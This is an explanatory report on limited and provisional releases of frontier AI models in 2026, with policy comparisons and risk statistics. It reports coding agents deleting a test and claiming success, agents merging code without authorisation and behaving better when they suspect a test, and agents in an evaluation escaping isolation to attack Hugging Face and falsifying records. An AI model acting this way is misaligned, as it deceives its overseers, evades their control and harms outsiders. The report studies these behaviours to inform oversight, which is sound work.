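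The voluntary framework was ready in early August, but the White House decided not to publish it. Its coverage threshold was already classified under the June order. The framework itself was not classified, but an official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Fortune (2026) reported that neither the public nor much of the industry knew which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were.

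*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) reports some leaked terms. Sources described a 30-day government review before release, with the model kept in a high-security environment and detailed logs of who used it. They said the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it defines neither term clearly. It excludes open models, whose release can't be undone because anyone can download the weights.

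Google followed a similar path with Gemini 4 Carbon, which it announced on 28 October. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* reports that a group of cyber defenders got the model first, and that Google planned to add trusted partners gradually and was taking part in the government's voluntary testing. Google promised everyone else access "as soon as possible", and opened the model to developers, businesses and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Consumers needed a subscription that starts at $100 a month in the US (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*).

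### How the releases compare

The table compares each release, and the August framework, with the five parts of a provisional category. "Not public" marks terms that may exist but that the parties have not disclosed.

| Release | Limited permission | Stated question | Data duty | End date | Exit decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Smaller versions first, by OpenAI's choice | Partly: misuse, detection and bias | None | None | OpenAI published the full model |
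| Mythos Preview, from April 2026 | Partners only, for cybersecurity | How to secure software; nothing specific about the model's risk | Anthropic's own promise to report within 90 days | None | None; partners moved to a standing programme |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | None at launch; the directive then barred foreign nationals | Not public | Not public | None announced | Government lifted the controls without publishing its reasons |
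| GPT-5.6, June–July 2026 | About 20 companies | Do the safeguards stop misuse without blocking normal work? | Not public, if any | None; "coming weeks" | Broad launch after government tests; the two sides dispute whether it needed approval |
| August 2026 framework | Early access for the government, then trusted partners | Hacking ability; the threshold is classified | Reportedly logs of who uses the model; the rest is not public | Up to 30 days for the government's early access | Officially the company's; any criteria are not public |
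| Gemini 4 Carbon, October–November 2026 | Selected cyber defenders | None known | Not public, if any | None | Google opened access |

GPT-5.6 comes closest to the definition. Its preview had a limited group of users, a real question to answer, and an outside authority testing the model before the wider release. After the Fable 5 directive, OpenAI could hardly assume that the government would not intervene, so the preview was no longer an ordinary staged release. But OpenAI had no published duty to report what happened to users during the preview, and outsiders could not tell what result would have delayed the launch.

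Without end dates, Medicare's CED programmes lasted for years, but the limited releases of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4 Carbon each lasted only 13 days. This is probably because a limited release reduces an AI developer's sales. Unlike a drug company that owes a study, OpenAI could sell GPT-5.6 to only about 20 customers while its competitors sold to everyone else. Since developers have a strong reason to finish a limited release quickly, an end date would need to come with a minimum length or a minimum amount of evidence.

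### Repairing software and measuring risk

By far the largest published results come from Project Glasswing and are mostly about other people's software. In the first weeks, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

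Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The model reported 6,202 high or critical flaws. By 22 May, security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of them. About 91 per cent of those checked were real, and 62 per cent were as serious as the model had estimated. Repair was far slower, and maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had told them about. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked the company to slow down.

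Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complains that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold them, because publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. It also noted that the usual 90-day period for repairs had barely begun. But a later review by the security firm VulnCheck found that less than 10 per cent of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger had reached the maintainers. In 18 cases, somebody had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

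A head start like this makes a later release safer but provides no evidence of how dangerous that release would be. In the worked example, if defenders use the head start to prevent 40 per cent of the loss from a harmful product, blind release is worth 0 instead of −60, even though the chance of detection is unchanged. The benefit also depends on people repairing the flaws they find, so the number of flaws found is a poor measure of how far the loss has fallen.

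The Glasswing results provide some evidence about capability, since a model that finds thousands of serious flaws for defenders could find them for attackers too. The UK's AI Security Institute also reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks. The Glasswing results provide much less evidence about how many users would attempt an attack, or how often the safeguards would stop them. Anthropic chose the participating companies because it trusted them, and they were using the model to protect their own systems, so they were unlikely to provide that evidence.

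Some of the more direct evidence about risk came from use inside Anthropic. The company's system card describes problematic actions by early versions of Mythos Preview, and problems Anthropic found in its safety processes after staff had used the model. Tests before release also contributed evidence. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by early May, including some of unreleased models. CAISI's earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI uncovered vulnerabilities that the companies later patched.

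The clearest lesson about a safeguard came from Fable 5, which was not a limited release. Before the launch, Anthropic, two governments and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards, and no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Amazon's researchers then reported a narrow one. Finding it led to a better classifier, but nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawal. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on four things:

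- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works for
- how much effort an attack would still need
- how easily others could discover the method

If a government and a developer agreed on a scale like this before release, they would have the kind of trigger that the flubendiamide agreement lacked.

### A needed check or an unaccountable licence?

Supporters of government review argue that a model's dangerous abilities should be discovered before the public has access to it. In *Check Before Launch*, written for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) points out that the United States checks cars, medicines and nuclear technology before release, and calls for mandatory vetting of the most powerful AI models. Under a voluntary scheme, a developer can withdraw at any time. Sexton also considers CAISI's $15 million budget far too small for systematic testing.

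But Sexton does not defend what happened in June. The directive came after another company made a report to officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations, and the administration never explained why it later lifted the controls. He thinks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities, but the administration treated it very differently. He asks whether the administration was predisposed to punish Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, but there is no good way to tell without published criteria.

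The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, goes further in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, arguing that the president has taken control of frontier releases without explicit authority from Congress and in near-total secrecy. In its view, the directive made the later requests voluntary in name only, because every developer had seen what could happen to a company that displeased the government. The administration could also choose "trusted partners" for political reasons without anyone finding out. Senate Democrats also complained in August that the government's approach was "unpredictable", according to Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*.

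The two readings are compatible. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law. Several bills in Congress would create such a process. The remaining disagreement is partly about speed. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another think tank, warned that innovation could move "at the speed of Washington", and IBM's chief executive wanted reviews to take a few days or weeks. The 13-day previews fell within that range, although the government had also been looking at GPT-5.6 for about a month beforehand.

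"De facto licensing" fits the events of June and July better than the White House's claim that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI changed its launch plans at the government's request, two weeks after the government had forced a model from its competitor Anthropic off the market. But this is a strange sort of licence, because export controls apply to foreign nationals. The directive affected American users only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American. A developer that verified its users' nationality could presumably have kept serving Americans, however dangerous the model was.

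An informal licence is also hard to challenge. The makers of Makena, flubendiamide and sinCephalea each had a hearing or a court case, which delayed removal but forced the regulator to defend its reasons. If OpenAI's preview had lasted months, the company would have had no refusal to appeal, because officially it had never needed permission.

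## What can a limited release reveal about frontier AI risks?

A preview as short as the 13-day ones of 2026 can reveal some kinds of harm, but even a much longer one would miss others. Whether a preview reveals a harm depends mainly on how often the harm occurs and whether anyone can notice it.

| Kind of risk | Examples | What a month of limited use can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent and visible | Wrong advice; common kinds of misuse | Roughly how often it happens |
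| Frequent but diffuse | Emotional dependence; effects on people's work | Little, without a comparison group |
| Rare and severe | Help with a major attack | Almost nothing, unless someone records near misses |
| Hidden or delayed | A model that behaves differently when the stakes are high | Almost nothing, however many people take part |

### Sorting risks by how visible they are

Limited use is a good way to measure common failures. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases of overstated success in about 2 per cent of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, which are AI systems that write and change software largely on their own. In one case, the agent deleted a software test it could not convert, then reported that it had converted the set of tests. Severe cases of evading oversight, such as merging code without authorisation, were about as common.

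At that rate, 8,600 sessions contain about 170 cases of each behaviour, and chance alone would shift the estimate by only about 0.3 of a percentage point either way. The choice of sessions matters more, because they came from a public dataset and from the traffic of Zhang's own organisation, Transluce, and the rate among other users could be quite different. A user who trusted the agent's summary would also have missed the deleted test, so even a common failure may be visible only in the session records.

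Diffuse harms are common too, but they can't be traced to a single session. Suppose 10 per cent of people would become emotionally dependent on the AI models they already use, and a new model raises this to 12 per cent. Among 100 million users, that is two million more people. A developer that surveys only its own users will find the 12 per cent but can't tell how much of it the new model caused. With a randomly chosen comparison group, researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

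A model might also behave well in everyday work and badly only when the stakes are high, for example when it has a chance to weaken the controls on itself. Ordinary users rarely create such situations, so uneventful sessions provide almost no evidence about how the model would behave in them.

### What 600,000 quiet sessions prove

Suppose a developer gives 1,000 people access to a model for 30 days, and each of them holds 20 sessions a day. That makes

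1,000 × 20 × 30 = 600,000 sessions.

Suppose a limited release covers 600,000 sessions and nobody sees a serious incident. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3/600,000, or one in 200,000 sessions. If the developer opened the model to the public and it handled a billion sessions a day, that rate would mean 5,000 serious incidents every day.

This assumes that someone notices every incident. If people notice only a tenth of them, the bound is ten times weaker, so the true rate could be one in 20,000, or 50,000 incidents a day at full scale.

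The same gap in reporting also lowers the chance of detection. If the true rate is one in 200,000, we would expect about three incidents during the month. The chance of detecting at least one is 95 per cent if people notice every incident, but only 26 per cent if they notice one in ten. At 26 per cent, a ban would be better than a pilot in the earlier worked example, even if removal were certain.

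A longer pilot would not help much. The developer would need three billion sessions without an incident to bring the bound down to one incident a day at full scale. The pilot's 1,000 users would need about 410 years to reach that number, while the public would need three days.

The calculation also treats every session as a separate chance of harm, although many harms depend more on the person than on the session. If a model encourages delusions in people who are prone to them, 600 sessions with someone who isn't prone provide little more information than one, so the effective sample is closer to 1,000 people than to 600,000 sessions. An uneventful month would still be consistent with three in every thousand users being vulnerable, or 300,000 people among 100 million users.

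### The wrong users and missing reports

The first users in a limited release are rarely typical. Suppose one member of the public in 10,000 would try to use a model for serious crime. A random group of 1,000 people has about a 10 per cent chance of including such a person. A group of trusted partners has a much smaller chance, because the developer vetted them partly to exclude such people. If none of the partners misuse the model, that is some evidence that the vetting worked, but it reveals little about how well the safeguards would stop criminals. Statisticians can often correct for an unusual sample by giving extra weight to the kinds of people it under-represents, but that doesn't work if the sample contains none of them.

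People who misuse a model, such as fraudsters, also have good reason not to report it, whereas a customer who gets bad advice may complain. The developer has to find the misuse in its records, usually with automated screening that works best on patterns that have already been identified. Someone who spreads a task over several accounts, or several companies' models, may never have a single session that looks alarming.

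People harmed outside the developer's view, such as scam victims, may not know that AI was involved or which model was used. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) favours a system for reporting adverse events after deployment, because even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm. It adds that existing regulators could deal with some of the problems uncovered this way without new AI-specific powers. Such a system would give victims and their banks or doctors somewhere to report harm, but investigators would still struggle to connect a harm to a particular model unless they could compare the reports with developers' records.

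As with health apps, updating the model partway through the release also weakens the evidence. If the developer changes the model halfway through the month in the example, the bound for the final version is only one in 100,000.

### Can a study keep up with the models?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) over *t* months.

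| Length of study | A scheme of similar length | Growth in task length over that time |
|---|---|---|
| 13 days | The GPT-5.6 preview | 1.09 times |
| 1 month | The example of 1,000 users | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | A first test period under the EU AI Act | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | The standard German app trial | 10 times |
| 20 months | The average German app trial | 47 times |
| 3 years | A fairly quick decision on a cancer drug | About 1,000 times |

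The longer rows assume that the trend continues, which is not guaranteed. The doubling time seems fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. Within that range, horizons would grow by a factor of about 8 to 13 over 12 months. The horizons of individual models are less certain, and a systematic error in the human task times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

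The tests also go out of date. Most tasks used in the original measure took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so METR has had to build harder ones.

A model that works alone for a day has more opportunities to go wrong unseen than one that stops after an hour, although danger does not necessarily grow in proportion to task length. A study of the shorter-running model may miss problems that only the longer-running one can cause. Findings about how people become attached to AI models probably carry over to new models better than findings about what a model can do. A six-month study could therefore be worth running for what it shows about emotional dependence, even if its findings on hacking are out of date by the time it ends.

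### Comparison groups, exposure and near misses

A limited release makes it fairly easy to form a comparison group, because the developer has to make some people wait anyway. Suppose 8,000 people apply. The developer gives a randomly chosen half the model at once and the other half a month later, and surveys everyone just before the second half gets access. With 4,000 people in each group, the study would be large enough to detect the rise in dependence from 10 to 12 per cent, provided nearly everyone answers.

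Some of the people waiting for access will use a competitor's model, so the study compares the new model with what people would otherwise use rather than measuring the effect of AI as a whole. That comparison is usually more useful for a decision about one model. A bigger weakness is that the comparison ends when the second group gets access, so it cannot detect effects that take longer than a month to appear.

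Comparison groups may also become harder to maintain as people get used to AI. METR has been changing its study of software developers' productivity because AI use alters how people work. This is another reason to assign people to groups at random before anyone has built a routine around the new model.

Researchers also need to choose a unit for measuring exposure. Sessions work well for a chatbot that answers questions. But one session with an agent that runs overnight may include thousands of actions, so the hours it ran unsupervised or the number of changes it made to outside systems would be more informative.

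Near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't, can provide evidence about rare harms even in a small release. An agent might try to use a password it had no permission to use and fail, or the last of several safeguards might block a dangerous answer that the others had let through. Suppose there are 100 near misses for every serious incident. If 600,000 sessions produce no near misses, the upper bound on the rate of serious incidents falls from one in 200,000 sessions to one in 20 million, or from 5,000 incidents a day at full scale to 50.

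Nobody knows the ratio of near misses to harmful incidents for AI, and a change to the safeguards could alter it, so near misses are more useful as warnings that something needs fixing. California's regulator used them this way when it barred Waymo from freeways after incidents in which nobody was hurt. As with other evidence of harm, the rules would need to treat reporting a near miss more leniently than concealing it.

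### How much does a model help a novice?

Researchers can study some severe harms without waiting for anyone to attempt them. In an uplift study, they give one group access to an AI model and measure how much better that group does at a difficult task than a group without access. The task can be harmless but require skills that a dangerous project would also need.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest and longest randomised trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. AI models helped novices start tasks and get further through the experimental steps, but did not increase the number who finished within the study period. This is somewhat reassuring about the models available in mid-2025, but less so about newer models or people with more time and determination.

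The participants also varied widely in how much they used AI, from hardly at all to 1.4 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process), so an average over all of them includes people who barely used it. Participants received four hours of training beforehand, and the researchers think novices with more practice might have done better. They also suggest that written tests of biological knowledge, which often use expert terminology, may overstate how useful a model is to a beginner.

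*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on tasks that can be done on a computer. Ten without a scientific background worked through written and multiple-choice tasks over two months, and 47 with scientific training and programming experience typically did one longer task each. With so few people, only a large effect would be clear. Studies like this need no laboratory, so researchers could repeat them for more models, but success on these tasks does not show that someone could do the physical work. An occasional laboratory trial could check whether the two kinds of study still agree.

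Both kinds measure how much damage could result if a model's safeguards failed, which an absence of incidents among trusted partners cannot show. They do not measure how many people would try to misuse the model or how often its safeguards would stop them.

### Can laboratory tests be trusted?

Models often suspect they are being tested, which is probably the best argument for collecting evidence from real use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model internally treated the situation as a test, and this affected a real choice it made. The share was between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. These figures do not show whether the suspicion made the choices safer or more dangerous, and cheema criticises Anthropic for saying little about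 that.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which a task tempted models to take an illegitimate shortcut. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the share of attempts in which Fable 5.2 took the shortcut fell from 34 per cent to 7 per cent. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that a test could make a model look much safer than it is.

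Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found an error in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compared how six models dealt with warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. Giving the correct purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from giving an incorrect one. The line that peralice added also named what the benchmark measured, which may help explain the line's effect on Fable 5.2.

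Because the error can be in either direction, testers cannot correct for it with a fixed adjustment. They can measure it by comparing each model's test results with its behaviour in use, as OpenAI has begun to do. A limited release could provide the data on behaviour in use before millions of people have access. For rare harms, this may be its most useful contribution, since the comparison would show how far to trust the tests that cover them.

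Real use cannot replace those tests, though. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) puts models in simulated high-stakes situations that ordinary customers would almost never create. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while acting as research assistants in a simulated frontier AI company. They also examined whether the models could tell the simulation from real deployment. Testers can repeat such a simulation as often as they like, but arranging the same situation in a real company would be reckless.

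Outside testers often have too little time to test a model well. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) notes that they usually get days with a model, not weeks. The testing groups AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so little time, testers cannot adapt their methods or repeat tests that went wrong, so they are more likely to miss a dangerous ability.

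Testers can miss rare harms in the version that customers use, because its safeguards can hide what the underlying model is able to do and limits on use may prevent testers from running enough trials. During a limited release, a developer could give testers several weeks with a version that has fewer safeguards. The delay before full release would then produce evidence about rare harms even if customers' sessions produced none.

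### The Hugging Face intrusion

Testing a model before release can harm outsiders. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating their hacking skills. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They ran on several models, including one internal to OpenAI. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake.

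AISI had a smaller incident of its own, in which agents in a cybersecurity test went beyond their task and acted against real people. It had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, which made the test more realistic but also dangerous. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they run. It resumed most of its evaluation work by October.

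In the earlier worked example, the harm from a pilot was proportional to the number of users, but the Hugging Face attack needed no customers. A data duty that began with the first outside user would not have covered the attack, even though OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents by then.

The agents also influenced one another, whereas the session calculation assumes that they misbehave independently. After one agent set up the main channel, hundreds of others found it and joined in, so the attack was closer to one event than to 700 independent ones. A test with only a few agents would probably have missed it. Similarly, a limited release in which each customer runs one agent provides little evidence about what thousands of agents might do together.

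### Who investigates an incident?

Early reports of an incident can be wrong about its cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* described the attack as an attempt to steal solutions to the test. METR later concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring worked. The two explanations call for different fixes, since hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that attack outsiders to learn about their grader.

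Even before that investigation, METR wanted AI companies to log such incidents systematically and examine the most serious ones in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work or at least review it.

The Hugging Face review shows how much work an investigation can take. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had to examine more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents under investigation had falsified small parts of the record. Investigators therefore also need records that the agents cannot alter.

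OpenAI gave METR free use of its models for the experiments but no other payment. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, but METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. METR also admits that, while drafting, it considered whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It stands by its findings, but an investigator with a legal right to the records would not have to worry about being invited back.

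## Is provisional release better than full approval or disclosure alone?

The law has to settle what happens to a model while nobody knows whether it is safe. Under full approval, the model stays off the market until a regulator accepts the developer's evidence. Under disclosure alone, the developer releases the model when it likes and publishes what it knows about the risks. Provisional release lets some people use the model for a limited time, and the permission lapses without evidence that the model is safe.

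### Approval before release

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid version of a common strep throat drug after checking its taste, look and smell. Nobody had tested whether it was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, a toxic ingredient of antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, argues that frontier AI may be where drugs were just before that disaster, and proposes a series of gates based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs:

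1. Before training a model that will use more than a set amount of computation, the developer applies for authorisation. It describes the model, the timetable and the capabilities it expects, and the regulator verifies its safety and security measures.
2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the regulator lists what the model must satisfy before release. The developer plans experiments to test each requirement.
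3. After training, the regulator checks the results of those experiments against the list.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card, which sets the conditions for legal use and the safety measures that must continue after release.

The gates start before training because a developer can use a model internally without ever selling it, and thieves can steal the weights at any stage.

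Gates make the most sense for irreversible harms. In the worked example, a pilot was worth about −59 if a harmful product did its full damage at pilot scale, while laboratory tests that caught half of harmful products were worth +15. A gate also gives the developer a strong reason to do the tests. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain in *An FDA for AI?* that a regulator usually sets a higher bar than the firm would set for itself, so the firm tests more. A firm that expects to seek approval for later products also has a reason to keep the regulator's trust.

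In the worked example, testing before release is better than a pilot if the tests catch a larger share of harmful products than the pilot would detect and remove. If the pilot has a 0.8 chance of detecting a harmful product and, as in the cancer drug record, a 0.53 chance of removing it once detected, the tests need to catch only about 42 per cent. That comparison leaves out the downsides of delay, and nobody knows what share of dangerous models today's tests would catch. Salvador says that reliable experiments and a complete list of requirements to test are among the main things still missing.

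Aviation shows that a regulator with decades of practice can help make deaths rare and still approve a dangerous design. Salvador reports only two deaths in American commercial aviation from 2010 to 2024, with over ten million flights a year. That count predates the January 2025 collision over Washington, which killed 67 people. It also excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people after the FAA had certified the plane.

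### Where drug-style approval fits badly

Carpenter and Ezell set out the conditions that make approval workable for drugs, without taking a position on whether it is the best way to regulate them. They identify four ways in which frontier AI fits those conditions poorly. Some of these problems are worse for provisional release than for full approval.

A drug regulator can say what it is regulating because a molecule stays the same and the law defines what counts as a new one. An AI developer keeps changing its model, and other companies adapt it for their own products. Full approval requires the model to stay unchanged for some weeks of testing. Provisional release requires it to stay unchanged for the whole trial, or requires someone to track every version, so the objection that AI models keep changing is at least as strong against provisional release as against full approval.

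Drug regulators also know roughly where to look for harm. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and researchers have standard ways to measure the damage and estimate its probability. AI involves what economists call Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes or perhaps even list them. This is a serious problem for an approval gate, because a test has to look for something in particular. Provisional release works somewhat better, because users can run into harms that no tester imagined, as they did when they became attached to GPT-4o. But an authority would still struggle to decide whether a pilot was worth running, because nobody could reliably estimate the chance of harm, which the worked example assumed was 10 per cent.

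The third problem is that AI risks may spread. A drug's side effects mostly stay with the patient, but a thief can copy stolen weights without limit. In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of agents joined a channel that one agent had set up. A gate has a clear advantage here, because a small release limits the damage only if harm stays roughly in proportion to the number of users.

Several organisations may share responsibility for what a model does. One trains it, another builds it into a service and a third uses that service on its customers. Pre-release approval can focus on the developer, but a provisional scheme depends on information about what happened to people after release. A bank or hospital may hold that information, so the duty to provide data would have to cover them too.

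One condition does look favourable. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best in an industry with few firms, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. Having so few labs would make either scheme easier to run.

### Disclosure without permission

Some American states have chosen disclosure. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws require large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident and New York gives them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California also protects whistleblowers. A similar Illinois law will also require annual independent audits from 2028,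 according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

None of these laws requires developers to get permission before release. That was partly a reaction to SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024 that would have made developers liable for some severe harms. After the controversy over that bill, state lawmakers put more weight on transparency and less on liability (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus around publishing safety frameworks.

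Supporters think disclosure can produce much of the evidence without giving officials a veto. Once a company has published its framework, employees, journalists and prosecutors can compare its conduct with its promises. Incident reports from several companies can reveal a pattern that no single company would notice. Useful models reach the public without delay, and officials cannot block them for political reasons. The government's secretive handling of releases in 2026 made political interference of that kind easier to imagine. Some developers also accept the approach. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has urged Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and plans for reducing risk before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

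Disclosure alone doesn't require anyone to answer a particular question or to decide by a set date whether the model stays available. The developer sets its own risk thresholds. A count of incidents is also a poor measure of safety without knowing how much the model is used, just as the federal count of driverless car crashes is without the distance driven.

What developers must report also depends on how the law defines an incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, though they also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so the developer might not have had to report it under such a definition. A law like this would leave out many of the near misses that make rare harms easier to study.

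OpenAI has proposed something between disclosure and approval. Under its blueprint, government testing before release would be mandatory but could not block the release, and developers would have to wait for it only until a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the strength of such a requirement depends on whether CAISI, the government's testing centre, has enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The 1938 drug law had a similar weakness, since it gave the FDA only 60 days to reject a drug. Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster.

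### What provisional release adds

The case for provisional release is that it can show how real people use a model while the release is still small enough to stop. The developer loses its permission if it does not provide the data. Requiring full approval first keeps a possibly valuable model from everyone while testers examine it in artificial conditions. Disclosure alone makes the model available to everyone but leaves what anyone learns about it to chance.

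Critics object that provisional release turns the public into test subjects. In a sense it does, but so does ordinary release, which exposes more people, usually without a study. The objection therefore fits the case for requiring full approval before release better than the case for disclosure alone.

A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that an official status can make a product look safer than anyone has shown it to be. Some German app makers advertised their apps as clinically proven while the apps were still on trial, and a company that bought a provisionally permitted AI model might treat the permission as proof that it had taken enough care. A clear label would help direct users but would do little for a bank's customers, who may never learn which model the bank uses.

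An authority could also require tests before release and a provisional period afterwards. Suppose laboratory tests catch half of harmful products in the worked example, and those that pass enter a pilot with a detection chance of 0.8 and a removal chance of 0.53. The tests alone are worth +15 and the pilot alone is worth +2.6. Together they are worth

0.15 + 90 − 75 × (1 − 0.42) ≈ +47.

The first term is the value of the pilot, which is now slightly positive because the tests have removed half of the harmful products. The 75 is the expected loss from the other half if all of them expanded. The tests and the pilot may well miss the same harms, but even if the pilot stopped only half as large a share of what the tests missed, the combination would be worth about +31. On these numbers, whether there is a second stage matters more than the choice between a gate and a provisional release. The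 exception is harm that does its full damage during the pilot, which only the tests can prevent.

### Who consents for third parties?

Users of a provisional AI model could agree to its risks, much as patients in a medical study sign a consent form, although ticking a box at sign-up is a weak form of consent. But the victim of a fraud or cyberattack that the model made possible would not have agreed to anything, just as the pedestrian dragged by the Cruise taxi had not.

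Nobody could ask everyone whom a provisional release might harm, and a rule that every imposed risk needs individual consent would forbid ordinary driving. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2003) suggests instead that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, but most people gain from roads. A trial is harder to defend if the developer and its customers get the benefits while strangers bear the risk of fraud.

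In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, Ibo van de Poel (2016) treats introducing a new technology as an experiment on society. His conditions for such an experiment include the lack of another reasonable way to learn, containment of the risks, approval by a democratically legitimate body, and compensation where harm is irreversible. A provisional category created by statute could meet several of these. The first condition is difficult for frontier AI because it rules out using the public to learn what a laboratory test could have shown.

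In the United States, FDA rules let researchers test some emergency treatments on patients who are unable to consent, for instance because they are unconscious. In place of consent, the researchers must consult the community and publicise the study beforehand, and an independent committee must monitor the data. An AI trial could adopt all of these safeguards. But the patients have a life-threatening condition and stand to benefit directly from the treatment, while most third parties in an AI trial are not in that position. The precedent therefore supports public notice and independent monitoring more than it supports exposing third parties to risk without their consent.

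### Can a demand for evidence become an excuse?

Provisional schemes rest on the idea that evidence should come before a final decision. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demands for more evidence can delay action. They cite the debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when such demands helped to protect the industries. They add that the available evidence on AI is lopsided, because researchers can more easily document harms that have happened before and are simple to measure, and companies choose what to disclose about other harms.

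Their remedy is to start with rules that produce evidence. Their 15 regulatory goals include registration of models, risk assessments by outsiders and reports on monitoring after deployment. A duty to gather data would fit on that list. But a provisional category could become the kind of delay they warn about if a company under pressure could always point to a study in progress. Some of Medicare's CED programmes ran for more than a decade.

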